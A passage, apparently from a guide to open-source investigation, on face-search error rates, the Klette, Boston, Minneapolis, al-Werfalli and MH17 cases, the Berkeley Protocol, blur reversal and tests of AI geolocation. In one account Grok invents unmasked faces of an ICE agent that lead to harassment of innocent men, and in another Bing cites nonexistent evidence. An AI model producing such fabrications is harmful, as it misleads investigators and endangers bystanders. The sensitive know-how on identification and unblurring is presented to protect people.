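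The engine compares the new list with all the stored ones. A common measure of similarity between two lists *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

It is 1 when the lists point in exactly the same direction and around 0 when they have nothing in common. The engine ranks the stored faces by this figure and shows those above a threshold.

Suppose the right man's photo scores 0.71, his brother's 0.68, and two strangers' 0.61 and 0.58. With the threshold at 0.55, the user sees all four. At 0.65, the user sees only the two brothers, and at 0.75 there are no results, although the right man is in the collection. A threshold of 0.70 would return only the right man, but nobody could know to choose it without already knowing which photo was his.

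Some services show the similarity as a percentage, which is easy to misread as the chance that the two people are the same. That chance also depends on how many faces the engine searched and whether the right person was among them. The GIJN guide describes Betaface, a tool that compares two uploaded faces, and says that only scores above 80% are worth double-checking.

Commercial face search engines can be very good. IAPP's *Paid face search engine finds photos from across the internet* summarizes a test in which The New York Times tried PimEyes on its own journalists. The service mostly found the right people, even when they wore sunglasses or a mask or had their heads turned. But journalists have many photos online, so they are an easier test than an infantry private.

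PimEyes also leaves out social media sites. Tristan Lee, a co-founder of the non-profit outlet Decoherence Media, used it and a rival, FaceCheck, to help name people in photographs from the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. He says in Indicator's *How researchers identified over 400 people in the Epstein files* that PimEyes rarely returns the wrong person. FaceCheck makes that mistake much more often, he says, but seems to cover more of Facebook and Instagram.

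Lee's team chose cautious settings for their main face recognition software because they would rather leave someone unnamed than name them wrongly. They flagged the less certain matches for review, and Lee ended up looking through all 25,000 images himself. The computing cost about $200, but the project took two months, much of it spent on such checks.

Uploading a photo of someone's face is also risky, since they can't change their face after a leak as they could a password. The GIJN guide notes that the search services reveal little about their methods or even where they are based, so an investigator can't be sure what happens to a witness's picture. Malwarebytes' *9 million images of people's faces exposed by reverse lookup service* reports that a researcher could open images held by one such service, ClarityCheck, without a password. The company disputed that the images were publicly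 exposed, saying that a visitor needed an unlisted address, but the researcher had found the addresses in the site's code.

### What a match is worth

Take the invented figures used earlier: ten million faces and one false match per million comparisons, or ten strangers per search on average. Suppose also that the right person is in the collection half the time and that the engine finds them in 90% of those cases. The expected number of right hits is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 per search, so over many searches the share of hits that are right is

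0.45 / (0.45 + 10) ≈ 4%

A stricter threshold improves this but doesn't solve it. If it cuts false matches to one in ten million and the system finds the right person only 70% of the time, 26% of hits will be right.

A clue that has nothing to do with the face does much more. Say the man in the footage has a tattoo on his hand that one stranger in 1,000 also has. At the original threshold, the ten wrong hits shrink to an expected 0.01, while the right man keeps his place. The share of remaining hits that are right becomes

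0.45 / (0.45 + 0.01) ≈ 98%

This is why published guidance stresses corroboration. Even so, a newsroom that named fifty people on evidence this strong would, on average, accuse about one innocent person.

The jump from 4% to 98% depends on the assumption that the strangers in the results share the extra clue no more often than strangers in general. This assumption often fails, and the table compares the tattoo with two clues for which it does. The table's figures also assume that the right man, if found, always passes the extra check.

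| Evidence | Right hits per search | Wrong hits per search | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face search alone | 0.45 | 10 | 4% |
| Plus an independent clue that 1 stranger in 1,000 shares | 0.45 | 0.01 | 98% |
| Plus a clue that 1 lookalike in 20 shares | 0.45 | 0.5 | 47% |
| Plus a second face tool that accepts half the lookalikes | 0.45 | 5 | 8% |

The third row describes a clue that only seems rare. Perhaps one person in 1,000 is a heavily built man in his fifties from a particular region, but the engine has already picked out people who look like the man in the video, and they are much more likely than other strangers to share his age, build and ancestry. Relatives are even harder to rule out. A brother may have the same surname, home town and regiment as well as nearly the same face, so clues that would eliminate almost any stranger would not eliminate him.

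The last row shows the mistake that experienced people make. Two face tools both measure resemblance, even if they come from different companies, so a stranger falsely matched by the first has a good chance of being falsely matched by the second. An investigator who treated the second tool as an independent test with a one-in-a-million false-match rate would calculate a certainty of more than 99.99%, when the true figure in this example is 8%.

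Van Ess, who wrote the standard beginner's guide, made a mistake of this kind himself in March 2022. The Russian embassy in London had posted a video of a woman who said she was in the besieged Ukrainian city of Mariupol and blamed Ukrainian fighters for blowing up a theatre where civilians were sheltering. Half an hour later, Van Ess identified her in a tweet as a woman from Magadan, in Russia's far east. AlgorithmWatch's *War Crimes OSINT, Harassment, Doxxing Police and Protesters* recounts that he relied on a PimEyes result and a confidence score from Microsoft's Azure. The two agreed, but he later posted that the match was wrong.

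Several hits for one person can mislead in the same way. If a stranger resembles the man in the video and has twenty photos online, the engine may return all twenty, but together they show little more than that the twenty photos are of the same person.

Investigators can also weaken a clue by checking many details until one matches. Suppose someone compares fifty details of each hit's life with the footage, and each detail has a one-in-1,000 chance of matching by accident. Any given stranger then has about a 5% chance of matching on at least one detail. With ten strangers in the results, that is about 0.5 false confirmations per search, no better than the third row of the table. It helps to write down which details would count before opening anyone's profile.

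Van Ess and Lee both warn that face recognition makes more errors on people who are not white. Lee notes that police have arrested many innocent people, nearly all of them Black or Brown, after a confident match. If the error rate for one group were ten times higher in the example, a search would return 100 strangers, and the tattoo would raise the share of correct hits to 82% instead of 98%.

### Daniela Klette

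One famous search did find the right woman, Daniela Klette, whom police had sought for about thirty years. German prosecutors say she belonged to the last generation of the Red Army Faction, a left-wing militant group that killed more than 30 people before it disbanded in 1998.

In 2023 a podcast team at the German broadcaster ARD asked Michael Colborne, a journalist at Bellingcat, to run pictures of Klette through publicly available face search tools. The search took about half an hour, according to Newser's *AI Tools Located Long-Sought Militant Suspect in Minutes*. Given Klette's wanted photo, PimEyes returned pictures of a much older woman who called herself Claudia Ivone and had regularly practised capoeira, a Brazilian martial art, in Berlin until the pandemic. Colborne tried several other tools and kept getting the same woman. NDTV's *Journalists Use AI Tools To Trace German Militant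 Before Cops Could* reports that he advised the team to follow the lead, and they passed it to the police.

The arithmetic above shows that this was the right way to treat it. The agreement between tools was encouraging, but they were all assessing the same likeness across several decades of ageing. The team had an alias and a circle of acquaintances that was some years out of date. That was plenty to start an investigation, but it didn't justify telling the neighbours that Claudia was a terrorist.

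The police arrested Klette on 26 February 2024 in a Berlin flat where she had registered as Claudia Schmidt. Minutes from Landtag Niedersachsen (2024), the state parliament of Lower Saxony, describe covert inquiries that led officers to a woman who closely resembled her. A search of the police's own face recognition network confirmed the resemblance, but officers were certain of her identity only after the arrest. Investigators said they also found DNA in the flat from both of her alleged accomplices, including on an electric toothbrush, according to Știrile ProTV's *Cea mai căutată femeie din Germania, condamnată la 13 ani de închisoare*.

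The link between the journalists' search and the arrest is less clear than many accounts suggest. Ynetnews' *Robberies, bomb plots and 30 years on the run*, for instance, credits her capture outright to face recognition. The police said in 2024 that a tip from the public had put them back on her trail the previous November, and a prosecutor declined to tell reporters whether the tip came from the podcast. It may well have, but the search shows what the tool can do even if the tip came from elsewhere.

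The case also started an argument in Germany about who may use such tools. According to heise online's *Debate about facial recognition*, the head of Lower Saxony's criminal police said his office interpreted the law as barring his investigators from using AI to search the internet for photos of fugitives, and he wanted that to change.

On 27 May 2026 a court in Verden sentenced Klette to 13 years in prison for armed robberies and other crimes committed while she was in hiding. The eight robberies tried brought in more than two million euros, according to DPA's *Ex-RAF terrorist Klette must serve 13 years in prison* (2026). The verdict didn't cover the group's attacks. Tanno's *Suspected former member of German left-wing militant group jailed after years* (2026) reports that Klette has not explicitly admitted to membership and that a separate case deals with what she allegedly did for the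 group. That case concerns three attacks in the 1990s, and federal prosecutors had charged her in it before the verdict, according to Tageblatt's *Warum der Generalbundesanwalt an Klette-Anklage festhält* (2026). Her two alleged accomplices are still at large.

### The Boston Marathon bombing

Crowds searching through photographs can make the same errors as a face search engine. On 15 April 2013, two bombs near the finish line of the Boston Marathon killed three people and injured hundreds. Users of the discussion site Reddit began searching spectators' photographs for men with suspicious bags. On 18 April, the New York Post put two young men from such pictures on its front page under the headline "Bag Men". The men had come to watch the race and had nothing to do with the attack, and the newspaper later settled their defamation suit.

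That evening the FBI published pictures of its two actual suspects and asked the public for help. Some people online thought one of them looked like Sunil Tripathi, a student at Brown University who had been missing for a month, and a former schoolmate tweeted that she thought she recognised him. During the night a Twitter user claimed the Boston police had named Tripathi over their radio, and journalists with large followings repeated it. Alexis Madrigal of The Atlantic later listened to the recordings and could not find Tripathi's name. By morning the police had identified the bombers as the brothers Tamerlan and Dzhokhar Tsarnaev. Four days later police recovered Tripathi's body from the water in Providence. His relatives had received a great deal of abuse while they were still looking for him.

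A public appeal works much like a one-to-many search of the faces the public remembers. If 100,000 people each compare a blurred picture with 500 faces they know, they make 50 million comparisons. Even if only one comparison in a million produces a strong likeness, that gives 50 candidates, and at most a few of them can be right. Many of the people who report a match will sincerely believe they recognise someone.

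The three apparent clues against Tripathi all depended on his resemblance to the suspect. His disappearance seemed sinister only because people already saw the likeness, and the rumour about the police radio circulated among people who had been discussing his name for hours. An official appeal can still work, because detectives can check tips in private and most of the people named will never know they were named.

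### The generated face in Minneapolis

On 7 January 2026, an Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agent shot and killed Renee Good, 37, in her car in Minneapolis. Bystanders filmed the agent, who wore a mask. Within hours, people on X were asking Grok, the platform's AI chatbot, to remove the mask from still frames, and it produced pictures of a man's whole face. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) reports that one of these pictures spread that evening with the name Steve Grove. NPR could not establish where the name came from.

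By the next morning, strangers were attacking at least two men called Steve Grove. One owned a gun shop in Springfield, Missouri. Tuquero (2026) reports in PolitiFact's *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* that he had never been to Minnesota but looked like the generated face. Meta removed his personal Facebook account and quickly rejected his appeal. The other Steve Grove was the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune, which was covering the shooting.

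An image model asked to remove a mask fills the covered area with a nose, mouth and jaw that would look plausible below those eyes, based on the faces it saw in training. The light that reached the camera never touched the agent's chin, so the frame has no information about it. Call the visible part of the frame *V* and the generated picture *G*. The model produces *G* from *V*, the user's request, its general knowledge of faces and some randomness, none of which depends on who was behind the mask except through *V*. For any candidate, then,

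P(candidate | *V*, *G*) = P(candidate | *V*)

The new face adds no evidence about who the agent is beyond what was in the original frame, unless the model matched him to a face in its training data and reproduced it, which nobody could tell from looking at the result. Other versions in circulation showed him smiling or holding his phone differently. Hany Farid, a specialist in image forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that such tools tend to invent facial details, so the result can be sharp and still useless for identification.

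The generated picture is worse than nothing, because it looks like a photograph and resembles real people. A face search engine would convert it into a list of numbers, as it would any other face, and return the closest match. The gun-shop owner resembled an invented face. Investigators who want to use the agent's eyes or build have to go back to the original frame.

Blurring a face mixes neighbouring pixels but leaves some of the information in the picture, and software can sometimes recover part of it. In *AI Can Rebuild Blurred Faces, So How Do We Protect People Now?*, human-rights researchers anlen and Ivens (2026) describe running a published photo of two children with blurred faces through commercial AI tools. The tools produced plausible faces that hinted at age and ethnicity but did not necessarily show the children's real features. They also recount a case from nearly twenty years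 ago in which investigators identified a criminal by reversing the spiral distortion he had applied to his own face. The researchers recommend covering faces with solid blocks of colour, which leave nothing to recover.

They go too far, however, in citing Minneapolis as proof that AI has removed the distinction between images that can identify someone and images that can't. A mask hides the lower face as completely as a black square does, so the software made that part up. The real danger was to people who happened to resemble the result.

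Chatbots are also unreliable at recognizing such pictures as AI-made. For *Stop Using AI to Unmask the ICE Agent Who Killed Renee Good*, Gizmodo gave Google's Gemini an AI-made image, and Gemini classified it as probably a real photograph. Gemini can detect an invisible watermark in images made with Google's own tools, but this image wasn't made with them.

Reporters had a much better clue, which didn't depend on guessing what the man under the mask looked like. Vice President JD Vance and Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem both said publicly that a car had dragged the same agent the previous June, which can have happened to very few agents that month. The details Vance gave matched an incident in Bloomington, Minnesota, described in a federal court filing that named the officer as Jonathan Ross. The Star Tribune, NPR and other outlets identified Ross as the man who fired, although the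 Department of Homeland Security refused to confirm the name.

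## Deciding what to publish and what to give to a court

Investigators who have correctly worked out a place or a name still have to decide whether to release it, and to whom. The journalists who found Daniela Klette's alias gave it to the police, while the reporters who worked out that Jonathan Ross had shot Renee Good published his name.

Sometimes a journalist decides to drop a story. Valeriya Yegoshyna is a reporter in Kyiv for Schemes, an investigative project of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty. In taz's *Open Source Technologie im Ukrainekrieg* (2026), she describes wanting to report on a girl murdered during the Russian occupation of Izium. The girl's relatives begged her to stop because they feared an exhumation. She told them the world had to know what had happened there. They answered that the girl's soul deserved peace, and Yegoshyna dropped the story.

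How much proof investigators need depends on who will receive the finding. A tip to the police can be based on a strong resemblance. According to the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), from the UN human rights office (OHCHR), UN commissions of inquiry mostly use the standard of "reasonable grounds to believe", while international courts usually require proof beyond reasonable doubt. The UN mission applied the "reasonable grounds" standard to the Minab school. Newsrooms set their own standard. A newspaper that names a suspect harms him immediately and without a hearing, which is a good reason to demand more than the reasonable grounds that would justify an arrest warrant.

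### The Berkeley Protocol

OHCHR wrote the Protocol with the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley. It is guidance for courts, UN missions, campaign groups and newsrooms, and it does not recommend particular software because software changes.

The Berkeley Protocol's professional principles are accountability, competence, objectivity, respect for the law and awareness of security. Accountability mostly means keeping a record of every step, since a court may call the investigator to explain what they did. Objectivity means testing several explanations at once. The ethical principles are dignity, humility, inclusivity, independence and transparency. Humility includes reporting one's own errors to whoever can limit the damage.

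The methodological principles are accuracy, data minimisation, preservation and security by design. Minimisation and preservation conflict because investigators should collect only what serves a stated purpose, but a video of a killing may disappear before anyone knows whether it matters. OHCHR therefore recommends that, before collecting an item, investigators quickly assess whether it seems relevant and reliable, whether it is likely to disappear, whether it is safe to download, and what duties come with holding it.

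That assessment is the second of six phases in a cycle: online inquiry, preliminary assessment, collection, preservation, verification and analysis. Suppose an investigator finds an execution video on Facebook. She notes the search terms that led to it and her reason for keeping it. She then saves the web address, the page's source code and a dated capture of the full page. OHCHR treats these three items as the minimum for a court. Ideally she also saves the video file, its metadata and the comments, and records her own name, her IP address and a hash.

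She stores one copy that nobody may alter and works on other copies. From then on she keeps a *chain of custody*, a dated record of who has held the file and what they did with it. If the hash later doesn't match, this record shows who could have changed the file and when. She then verifies the source, the file and the content separately, because an honest person can upload an unaltered file with the wrong caption. What she learns may lead her to search again.

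The investigator's records should include leads she ruled out or did not pursue. Prosecutors must give the defence any material that might help to clear the accused, and OHCHR advises investigators to plan for this if there is even a slight chance of a trial. If a face search returned four men and she pursued one, a defence lawyer will want to see the other three, along with any hillside that nearly matched the one in the image. Collecting in bulk makes disclosure harder, because prosecutors may have to review everything she gathered.

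Part of the Tadamon investigation would have broken these rules. OHCHR accepts invented profiles for watching public posts safely, but not for getting into restricted accounts or drawing information out of people. Üngör and Shahhoud used "Anna", a profile they had created two years before the Protocol appeared, to befriend and interview Amjad Yousef. They had recognised him in a photo before he accepted Anna's friend request, so the identification could stand without the interviews. Judges at the International Criminal Court could more easily exclude his admissions to Anna, because a violation of privacy is one of the few grounds on which they may exclude evidence. It therefore makes sense to keep anything obtained by deception separate from the rest.

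### People in the footage and people behind the camera

Under the Protocol, investigators owe a duty of care to witnesses, victims, bystanders, the accused and the people who posted the material. OHCHR tells them to consider leaving out details that could endanger someone, even if those details are already public. Facts that are harmless separately can identify a person when combined.

The guidance on personal information goes too far. It allows identifying details in a finished analysis only with the consent of the people involved and for a direct investigative purpose. This rule is sensible for victims and passers-by, but read literally, it would also let any suspect veto the use of his name, which can't be the intended meaning in a manual for prosecuting war crimes.

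A correct geolocation can endanger the person who filmed, because the exact spot where the camera stood is often somebody's window. One witness in Torez, in eastern Ukraine, was on the balcony of his home when he photographed the smoke trail of the missile that brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17. Anyone checking the direction of the smoke needs to know where the balcony is, but the same information could help someone find and punish him.

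OHCHR asks investigators to write reports that others can replicate and to remove details that create risks, but here an investigator can't fully do both. A reasonable compromise is to publish where the event happened, withhold the camera's position, crop out the window frame, and let a second team check the full analysis in private. A court may not allow these details to be withheld. Judges can order that a witness's identity stay secret, but OHCHR warns that they may refuse, so investigators shouldn't promise anonymity to someone who sends them footage.

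Published rules on faces differ partly because they serve different purposes. The GIJN guide allows face search if reporters cross-check the results and talk to an editor. OHCHR is stricter. It says that comparing human features usually takes forensic training, and that an untrained person's opinion can be wrong and prejudicial. The two rules are compatible as long as a match is treated only as a lead. Before a newsroom publishes the name, it needs evidence that would satisfy the stricter rule or that doesn't depend on the face. Yegoshyna also sets a high standard. She writes in taz that reporters can search photographs endlessly for the soldier who abducted someone, but only a survivor can identify him and only a genuine document can prove his service.

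In 2024, Human Rights Watch changed its rules for filming people who need anonymity. Its teams used to rely on darkness or blurring. According to anlen and Ivens, they now film such people facing away, behind an object or as a shadow, and keep landmarks out of the frame. This protects people the organisation interviews itself, but not bystanders in a clip from Telegram. Someone else has already recorded their faces, so an editor has to cover them.

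### How software reverses a blur

Some blurs preserve much more of a face than they appear to. Imagine a row of pixels with brightness values 60, 20 and 80, next to an unblurred pixel of 100. A simple blur replaces each value with the average of itself and its left-hand neighbour, giving 80, 40 and 50. Anyone who knows the rule can undo it from the edge inwards:

2 × 80 − 100 = 60

2 × 40 − 60 = 20

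2 × 50 − 20 = 80

This recovers all three original values. But if compression has changed the first blurred value from 80 to 81, the results are 62, 18 and 82, because the error passes along the row. Real blurs mix many more pixels, and online video contains many such errors. Software compensates by using assumptions about what faces look like, so its output is partly recovered and partly made up.

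An imperfect blur can put someone in danger even if nobody can restore the face. A police force with photographs of forty suspects can apply the same blur to each and see which result best matches the published image. Picking one person out of forty takes far less detail than finding a stranger on the internet.

The experts anlen and Ivens consulted would not guarantee that a blur applied today will resist future software, and anyone can save a published picture and try to unblur it later. They recommended covering faces, tattoos, number plates and buildings with solid blocks. Human-rights groups hesitate to use solid blocks because readers respond to a blurred face, which still looks like a person.

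The experts also suggested replacing the face with an AI-generated one and then blurring it, so that anyone who reversed the blur would recover the generated face instead of the real one. anlen and Ivens tried this on footage of a child crying in an ambulance and got an older man who seemed to be screaming in pain. The generated face could also resemble a real stranger, as happened in Minneapolis, and a group that generates faces in its own evidence makes it easy for opponents to attack its credibility. The solid block is the better choice for anyone at serious risk. The original can stay in restricted storage in case a court needs it.

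### Mahmoud al-Werfalli

On 15 August 2017, the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a commander in the Al-Saiqa Brigade, which was fighting for control of Benghazi in Libya. Middle East Eye's *Libyan warlord faces ICC warrant* called it the first ICC warrant based solely on evidence from social media.

The International Criminal Court's *Warrant of Arrest* (2017) cites witness interviews, the brigade's internal orders and reports by international organisations and research centres, as well as videos and posts. It covers seven incidents between June 2016 and July 2017, in which 33 people died.

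Videos were still central, because they showed both the killings and al-Werfalli's part in them. Lawyers call proof that a crime happened *crime-based evidence*, and proof that connects it to the accused *linkage evidence*. In the first three incidents he shoots prisoners himself. In the next three he raises his left hand and sweeps it down, and other men fire. The judges took the gesture to suggest an order. In the last video he reads from a document he calls a decree, to be carried out "today 17/07/2017", then gives commands as gunmen shoot hooded prisoners row by row, killing twenty people. The video appeared online on 23 July, which left little doubt about the date.

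Geolocation added little to the warrant. The International Criminal Court placed all seven incidents in "Benghazi or surrounding areas", with no coordinates. It noted data suggesting that someone may have uploaded the last video in the Benghazi area, but that doesn't show where the killings took place. A broad location was enough for jurisdiction, which required the judges to connect the killings with the conflict in Libya that the Security Council had referred to the court. Exact sites would have been more useful at a trial, because investigators could have searched them for remains, compared satellite images from before and after the killings, and checked whether witnesses described the right place.

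The court issued a second warrant in July 2018 and ended the case in June 2022, after prosecutors reported al-Werfalli's death, according to the International Criminal Court's *Al-Werfalli*. The videos met the "reasonable grounds" standard, but because there was no trial, no defence lawyer challenged them before trial judges.

### Flight MH17

A missile destroyed flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014 and killed all 298 people on board. *Dutch Court Convicts Three of Murder in MH17 Jet Downing Over Ukraine* recounts how Bellingcat examined soldiers' social media posts and images of the launcher, and linked the weapon, a Buk, to Russia's 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade. That finding concerned the launcher's origin, but the Dutch court had to decide whether four particular men, all from the separatist side, were guilty of murder.

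The District Court of The Hague first had to establish what had hit the aircraft and from where. Its *Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing* (2022) sets out the evidence for a farm field near Pervomaiskyi as the launch site, and that evidence doesn't include Bellingcat's work. Any geolocator would recognize much of the reasoning, but official experts had re-examined the material, and the judges had sources that the public could not have obtained.

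| Evidence | What it contributed | How the court tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-trail photos from Torez and Snizhne | Two directions that cross just west of Pervomaiskyi | Forensic examination of the Torez camera and memory card; meteorologists checked the photos |
| Witness M58, who served with the separatists | Saw a missile launch and then a Buk launcher with one missile missing | Several days of questions from the defence |
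| Satellite images of the field | Burnt-looking patch and wide tracks that appeared between 16 and 21 July | Comparison with film a journalist took there on 22 July |
| Intercepted calls and phone-mast data | Separatists discussing a Buk on its way to "Pervomaiske" | The phones' movements matched the launcher's route |
| Photos and videos of the launcher | Four missiles before the crash, three after it | Checks of place, time and signs of tampering |
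| Metal from the wreckage and a crew member's body | Parts specific to a Buk | Comparison with reference missiles |

Investigators can apply resection in reverse to the smoke-trail photos. If they know where two cameras stood, they can draw a line from each towards the same object. The object is where the lines cross. Nobody identified the photographer in Snizhne, but the buildings and landscape in the pictures showed where the camera had been.

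Witness M58 contradicted himself about times and distances. The court gave those details little weight but accepted what he could hardly have misremembered, such as the fighters' joy when they thought they had hit a military plane and their horror when they learned it was a civilian one.

The judges considered each kind of evidence strong in itself and found that the evidence as a whole left no reasonable doubt. They also found it inconceivable that anyone could have fabricated so many kinds of evidence so quickly and consistently without leaving a trace. A single geolocated clip lacks this protection against forgery.

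The District Court of The Hague sentenced Igor Girkin, Sergey Dubinskiy and Leonid Kharchenko to life imprisonment in their absence and acquitted Oleg Pulatov, according to its *Summary of the day in court* (2022). The launch site and the missile were the same for all four, so even a perfect geolocation could not have separated the guilty from the acquitted without evidence of what each man had done.

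The District Court of The Hague also criticised the authorities for what they had published. Investigators had shown the four men's names and photographs at a press conference in June 2019. The court called this a procedural shortcoming and a potential infringement of privacy, because it wasn't clear why the whole world needed the details when prosecutors might have told the victims' relatives in another way. The damage was limited, since the men were also on international wanted lists. The judges were harsher about a website on which prosecutors displayed evidence from the case file in May 2022, before the verdict and without the defence's arguments. They found that this violated due process but did not make the trial unfair.

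### A couple on an intercepted call

In spring 2022, Ukraine's security service published a recording of a phone call in which a woman told a man to go ahead and rape Ukrainian women, as long as he used a condom. Schemes identified the speakers as a Russian soldier and his wife. Yegoshyna testified in court in March 2025, and the wife was convicted. taz reports that an international arrest warrant has since confined her to Russia.

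Without a name, prosecutors would have had a shocking recording and nobody to charge. But the reporters had to do more than publish the name, because a court needs someone who can explain how they identified the person and answer questions about it. The agency that supplied the recording also had an interest in the war. The District Court of The Hague faced the same difficulty with material from that agency in the MH17 case. The court said it accepted the prosecution's use of the material partly because prosecutors had been open about where it came from and had it checked.

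### An AI answer as evidence

A vision-language model given a photo of an execution might respond with the name of a village or a soldier. The Protocol and the al-Werfalli and MH17 decisions all predate the general use of such models, so how they apply to this response can only be inferred, but they all support the same conclusion.

OHCHR tells investigators to record the name and version of any automated monitoring tool and what they entered into it. It also requires that a user or developer be able to explain automated processes in court. An investigator can easily record the prompt, the date and the model's version, but explaining why the model named a particular village is much harder, and the model's written reasons may not reflect how it reached the answer. The same prompt may also produce a different answer the next day, and the provider may withdraw the model before the trial.

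A good reputation doesn't solve this. In the MH17 case, Almaz-Antey, the Russian manufacturer of the Buk, argued for a different launch site. The District Court of The Hague accepted that the company had expertise, but because it was state-owned and had an interest in the outcome, the court would count its findings only if they were verifiable, transparent and reproducible. Pointing to its long experience was not enough. A provider that cites its model's high score on a geolocation test would be making much the same argument.

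An investigator can establish a location without relying on the model by matching the visible features to the map herself and having a colleague who hasn't seen the suggested answer repeat the work. Torres Sepulveda and Yolum (2025), in *Symposium on Open Source Investigation Labs*, count geolocation among the field's established methods, so judges can compare this work with a known practice. The investigator then testifies to the match. The model's suggestion, like the tip that sent the BBC's team to Zelevet, saves time, but the proof doesn't depend on it. She should still disclose the suggestion, along with any other places the model proposed, because the defence may fairly ask whether the first suggestion influenced what she saw.

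Naming someone requires more evidence than a facial match. If a model recognised a soldier by his face, its answer is evidence only of resemblance, and the investigator needs evidence of another kind, such as a unit record, a survivor who knew him or a friend's tagged photo. If prosecutors want to rely on a comparison of the faces, they should call a forensic expert. Before uploading anything, the investigator also has to find out where the provider stores images and who can see them. OHCHR includes both questions in its list for any new tool. An image of a suspect may also show the witness who filmed him, reflected in a window.

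## Using vision-language models to find a location

Investigators can treat a model's suggested location as a tip, but checking a tip takes time, so they need to know how often models are right and how close their guesses are. Bellingcat has tested this since 2023, and companies and universities have run larger tests. The models have improved a great deal. In recent tests, the best ones placed roughly a fifth to a quarter of photos within a kilometre of the right place, but well-known models still sometimes choose the wrong continent.

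### Bellingcat's tests, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 Bellingcat gave two chatbots, Bing AI and Google's Bard, some easy photos of Canadian cities and asked for coordinates. Bellingcat's *Can AI Chatbots Be Used for Geolocation?* reports that Bing placed a photo of Edmonton's city hall at a bridge that isn't in the picture. Bing came within a few hundred metres of a street corner in Ottawa, but Bellingcat had told it the city, and much of the evidence it gave didn't exist. It listed the camera's settings, although the file had no such data, linked to a missing photo album, and cited a "Parliament Hill" sign that isn't in the photo.

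By April 2025 Eliot Higgins, Bellingcat's founder, thought the models had improved dramatically. In a remark quoted by Willison (2025), he compared the change to swapping a hand whisk for an electric one, which does the job faster, though the cook still has to check the result.

Bellingcat ran 500 tests that June, using 25 of its own holiday photos and scoring the answers from 0 to 10. OpenAI's o4-mini-high did best. In August it repeated the tests with 20 of the photos, because it had published the other five. Bellingcat's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* found that Google's AI Mode now did best and that GPT-5 was considerably worse than o4-mini-high, which OpenAI had just withdrawn. Investigators therefore can't assume a newer version is better at this task.

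The third round, in October 2026, was harder. In *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, Postma and Ramalho (2026) gave each model 52 photos and asked for a single set of coordinates for each. The photos had never appeared online, so no model could find a copy of a photo or have memorised its caption. The test included versions of Claude, Grok, Gemini, ChatGPT and Mistral, along with Kimi, an open-weight model that anyone can download. It also included GeoSeer, a commercial geolocation service, and GeoClip, a specialised model that doesn't generate text.

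Anthropic's Opus and Fable and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. Several models placed at least 10 of the 52 photos within one kilometre, and the top performers placed more than half within 25 kilometres, but none came close to reliably finding the exact spot. GeoSeer's fast version declined four photos, Mistral's model declined one, Kimi gave no coordinates for one, and Gemini 4 Argon repeatedly timed out on one.

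A circle with a radius of 25 kilometres covers nearly 2,000 square kilometres, more than Greater London, but it is still a very useful lead if the alternative is searching a whole country. A one-kilometre circle covers about three square kilometres, which in a city can contain thousands of buildings. The two teams that located the Tigray massacre disagreed by only 250 metres, and a test that counts any answer within a kilometre as correct would have scored their answers equally.

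The test is too small to rank models that finished close together. Ten photos out of 52 is 19%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 32%.

### Why Bellingcat uses two scores

One of the two scores in Bellingcat's October test comes from GeoGuessr, an online game in which players look at a Street View scene and mark on a map where they think it is. The company doesn't publish its rule, but Haas, Skreta and colleagues (2023), in *PIGEON*, reverse-engineered it. On the world map, a guess *d* kilometres from the right place earns

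score = 5000 × exp(−*d* / 1492.7)

A perfect guess earns 5,000 points, one 0.5 kilometres off earns about 4,998, and one 5 kilometres off earns about 4,983. Even a guess 200 kilometres away, which may be in the wrong country, earns about 4,373. The score falls to half only at about 1,035 kilometres. *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version based on the size of the game's map, which amounts to replacing 1492.7 with 1491.7. At 200 kilometres the two versions differ by less than half a point.

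The formula works well for judging whether a model finds the general area, but the score changes little over the last few kilometres. Reducing an error from 5 kilometres to 0.5 adds 15 points, while reducing one from 204.5 kilometres to 200 adds 13, even though the second improvement would make no practical difference to an investigator.

Bellingcat therefore added a second measure, the Mean Log Score, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives the same credit for every tenfold reduction in error. The table compares the GeoGuessr score with a simple scale of this kind, invented here for illustration. It gives 0 points for an error of 10,000 kilometres and 100 for an error of 10 metres:

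log score = 100 × log₁₀(10,000 / *d*) / 6

| Error | GeoGuessr score (out of 5,000) | Illustrative log score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 km | 4,998 | 72 |
| 5 km | 4,983 | 55 |
| 50 km | 4,835 | 38 |
| 500 km | 3,577 | 22 |
| 5,000 km | 175 | 5 |

The choice of score can change which model ranks higher. Suppose model A is always off by 20 kilometres, while model B is off by 50 metres nine times out of ten and by 5,000 kilometres the tenth time. On the GeoGuessr formula, A averages about 4,933 and B about 4,517. On the log scale, A gets 45 and B gets 80. An investigator who checks every answer would much prefer B, because a wrong continent is usually easy to rule out and the other nine answers leave only a small area to search.

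A test by the fact-checking desk of The Paper, a Chinese news site, had a similar result. 澎湃新闻's *明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (2026) describes how the desk removed the location data from ten photos on colleagues' phones, each from a different country, and gave them to six models and tools. GeoSeer had the highest total on the GeoGuessr formula, followed by the Chinese chatbot Doubao. But the median error was 0.39 kilometres for the free version of ChatGPT and 0.63 kilometres for Geo-Sleuth, an open-source tool. Both were more precise on most photos but lost points because of a few large errors. The fact-checkers acknowledge that with ten photos and a single run, the order could easily change in a repeat.

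Another drawback of the GeoGuessr formula for investigators is that any guess scores higher than no answer, so declining to guess is never the best strategy, as Mao and colleagues point out. In an investigation, a confident wrong answer can waste a day, so a model that gave no location when a picture had too few clues would be more useful than its score suggested.

### Are the models better than people?

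Bellingcat ran its October test in response to a claim by Anthropic, the maker of Claude, that the best models are approaching superhuman ability at geolocating outdoor photos. Anthropic made the claim in *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), a study published in September of how much models could help someone find a military or intelligence target.

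It used 6,000 photos from the photo-sharing site Flickr, balanced by continent, after removing images that nobody could locate, such as extreme close-ups. The models received only the picture and could not use search or any other tool.

| Model | Median error | Share within 1 km |
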